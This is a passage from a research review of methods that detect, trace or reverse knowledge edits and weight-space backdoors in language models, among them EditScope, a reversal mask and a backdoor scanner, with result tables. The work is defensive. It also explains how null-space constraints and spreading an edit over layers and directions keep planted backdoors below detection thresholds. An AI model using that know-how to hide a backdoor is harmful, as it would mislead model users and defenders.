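Because the input tokens never change, the model can produce the right answer only by using differences between the matrices. The table shows how often it produced the right answer for edits outside the training set, some about relations (kinds of fact) in the training set and others about new relations.

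| Editing method | Model | Familiar relations | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

For r-ROME, an improved version of ROME, accuracy on familiar relations ranged from 88.5% to 99.7%. Youssef and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the very high probability that an edited model assigns to its new answer. They also trained a simpler classifier to identify which of 30 relations an edit concerned. It was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL, 57% for GPT-J and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing. A defender who knew that an edit had changed someone's employer to "CBS" would have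 far fewer prompts to check.

The accuracy is impressive, but the training data undermine the claim that the method works without the original weights. Someone has to make the 600 training matrices by editing the original matrix, and anyone who has that original can subtract it from the suspect one. Even a defender who received only the edited copies could average them and get close to the original, because each copy contains a different edit. EditScope would be more useful if a defender could train it on a related model or on further edits to the suspect matrix, but Youssef and colleagues report neither test.

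### Why AlphaEdit resists tracing

AlphaEdit's near-zero scores are the clearest failure in these experiments. Its edits were also much harder to remove. The best reversal rates were 81% in GPT2-XL, after removing 475 parts (about 30%) of each edited matrix, and 64% in Llama 3, after removing 2,162 parts (about 53%).

Youssef and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's null-space constraint makes the edit less prominent because it keeps the update away from directions that existing knowledge uses. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10, 6 and 4, and an edit adds a direction of strength 2 at right angles to all the existing ones. The edited matrix then has singular values of 10, 6, 4 and 2, and the original three directions are unchanged. In a full-size matrix, hundreds of trained directions can be stronger than the edit.

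Results from another experiment fit this explanation. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) tracked the strongest directions in Llama 3 while AlphaEdit made 10,000 edits in batches of 100. These directions changed little in the early rounds. By the end, the highest similarity score had fallen below 0.3, and the model's general abilities had collapsed. An attacker who plants one claim makes far fewer edits, so the strongest directions probably stay almost the same.

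The constraint hides an edit only from a defender who lacks the base model. With the base model, Sun and colleagues recovered the subjects of AlphaEdit edits almost as well as those of MEMIT edits. The backdoor method SteerEdit uses the same kind of constraint, so its edits may also be hard to trace without the base model.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues' mask is another way to reverse edits without the base model. It sets the same weights to zero whatever the edit. For ROME, they trained it on 3,000 separate edits and tested it on 1,700 others about the same ten relations. The table shows the results on edits outside the training set. An edit counts as reversed if the model prefers the original answer to the planted one.

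| Method | Model | Weights set to zero | Edits reversed | Top answer same as before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The percentages of weights refer to one edited matrix, although MEMIT changes several. The ROME mask reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama on ten relations that were not used to train it. The MEMIT results are weaker evidence that one mask works for many edits, because Holmov and colleagues made all 1,000 training edits in one batch and all 1,000 test edits in another. For each model, the mask therefore had to transfer only from one weight change to one other.

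Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress the original fact instead of overwriting it. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the planted answer 35 times as large as normal, and attention in later layers then amplified it. The MLP blocks in those layers still contributed much as before. The mask removed the extra attention, and the original answer usually came back. When they kept the mask in place while making new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the editing method depends heavily on the masked weights.

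In GPT-2 XL, the part of the update at the masked positions has a norm of only 1.85, compared with about 5.8 for a random 10% of positions, so the mask does not simply remove the largest changes. Setting a weight to zero also removes its trained value, so the mask may work partly by blocking a route that the edit depends on.

The explanation is better supported in GPT-2 XL, where the edited answer had an average probability of 87%, than in Llama 3.2, where it had only 0.02%. At such low probabilities, a preference for one answer over another is weak evidence of what the model would write.

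Like EditScope, the mask has to be trained on many known edits to the same model, so someone must have had the original matrix. But a developer could train the mask, publish it with the model, and let users apply it to copies they do not trust. Users would still need to know which layer to mask, and Holmov and colleagues did not measure the mask's effect on an unedited model.

### What a "suspicious" verdict is worth

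Most of these experiments start with a matrix known to be edited, but a model hub has to decide whether a whole model is safe. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) presents Neural Sentinel, a scanner for this task that can run with or without a base model. Without one, it inserts rare and special tokens into ordinary prompts as possible triggers, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks whether the output contains an action, such as starting a program or downloading a file. It then rates the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

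Tanveer tried the scanner on 22 models, five with backdoors and 17 without.

| Models | Rated "backdoored" | Rated "suspicious" | Rated "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner gives the "backdoored" verdict only when it has found a token that makes the model produce an action, so a reviewer can check the verdict by trying the token. In a modified Phi-4-mini, for example, the scanner found a token that led the model to request the program Notepad.

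Every clean model received a "suspicious" verdict, so that verdict gives the user almost no information. Rare tokens often cause unusual activity in normal models, and the scanner flags it as suspicious. If 10 of 10,000 models on a hub had backdoors, these rates would give 8 "backdoored" verdicts and 9,992 "suspicious" ones, including the two missed backdoors. A model rated "suspicious" would then have a 0.02% chance of being backdoored, down from 0.1% before the scan, so the verdict should make a user slightly less worried.

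The error rates are also very uncertain because so few models were tested. The true detection rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%, and the scanner might wrongly rate up to about 20% of clean models "backdoored". The real uncertainty is even greater, because Tanveer refined the scanner's rules using the same models, and some of the five backdoored models are variants of each other.

### Would these signs reveal a trigger?

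Youssef et al. and Holmov et al. tested only ordinary fact edits. A BadEdit backdoor has the same basic form, but it can add up to about 30 directions to each of three matrices. Whether it leaves the same signs as a fact edit depends on how the backdoor's strength is distributed, which Li et al. did not measure.

High row similarity might remain a sign of editing in older models. Having many directions does not necessarily weaken this sign, because their effects add up if most rows move the same way along each direction, as in ROME edits to the GPT models. Splitting the edit over three layers does weaken it, because the rise in similarity grows with the square of the update's size. If each layer's update were a third as large as a ROME update, the rise would be about a ninth as large. Based on the smallest increases that Youssef and colleagues measured, an edited GPT2-XL matrix would then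 still have about eight times its normal similarity, but an edited GPT-J matrix would have less than twice its normal similarity. In Llama 3, the sign was already absent for fact edits.

Whether an edit shows up among the strongest directions depends more on how it is spread. In the GPT-J-sized matrix, a rank-one edit with a norm of 6 would be well above the noise of the trained weights. An edit of the same norm divided equally among 30 directions would have a strength of about 1.1 in each, below the threshold of 1.8. One or two directions plausibly carry most of the trigger's effect, which would make the edit easier to see. But dividing the edit among three layers would reduce even a single direction to a strength of 2, barely above the threshold.

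MEMIT edits are the closest available comparison to BadEdit's, because the two methods use similar formulas and both edit several layers. Removing strong parts reversed up to 55% of single MEMIT edits in Qwen2.5 and up to 75% in Mistral, and the best results required removing at least 33 parts per matrix. For batches of 1,000 edits, removing 105 to 1,065 parts gave the best reversal rates, which were between 47% and 67%. BadEdit's batches are much smaller, so its edits may be about as hard to reverse as single MEMIT edits, or somewhat harder. This is only a guess, because a trigger's keys resemble each other more than the keys of 1,000 unrelated facts do.

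The excess attention that Holmov and colleagues describe could well occur in a backdoored model too, because BadEdit changes the output at the trigger word and attention has to carry this change to the place where the model answers. Without the trigger in the prompt, though, a defender would see little of it. A defender can apply a trained mask without knowing the trigger, but the mask might not cover the weights that a backdoor uses, because the edits it was trained on all concerned facts about named subjects.

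EditScope could in principle be trained on known BadEdit edits to recognise a backdoor's output. But if the only possible outputs were "Positive" and "Negative", identifying the right one would reveal little. Zeng and colleagues' detector for Lazarus searches for a few extreme neurons, and there is no reason to expect BadEdit's update to create them.

Tanveer reports one direct test, on a GPT-2 model edited in the style of BadEdit and ROME. The edit was clear when the model was compared with its base. One row had changed by almost 17 standard deviations more than the average row, and the measure of how far the change lay in a single direction was 1.000. Yet the scanner rated the model only "suspicious", the same verdict it gave every clean model. It rates a model "backdoored" only if the planted output is an action, which this one was not. That rule would also exclude a model edited to call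 good films bad or repeat a false claim about vaccines. Because the change lay in a single direction, this model was closer to a ROME edit than to a BadEdit update made from 30 keys.

In another of Tanveer's experiments, the edit changed three MLP output matrices in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as many as BadEdit changes in GPT2-XL. Tanveer sampled 39 texts from the edited model, with no base model for comparison, and none contained the trigger or the planted output. A version of the same model with a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning produced its planted phrase in 31 of 39 texts. This difference makes sense, because poisoned training repeats the planted phrase in many examples, which the model can memorise, while an edit changes the response to particular keys that ordinary sampling may never produce. However, Tanveer tested only one model of each kind, so the difference may not hold in general.

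A literature search found no other test of a BadEdit-type model without its base, although one may exist. Researchers could learn more from a simple experiment in which they plant BadEdit triggers in several models, then apply the row-similarity test, the removal of strong parts, and Holmov and colleagues' mask. They could measure false alarms by applying the same three methods to clean fine-tunes.
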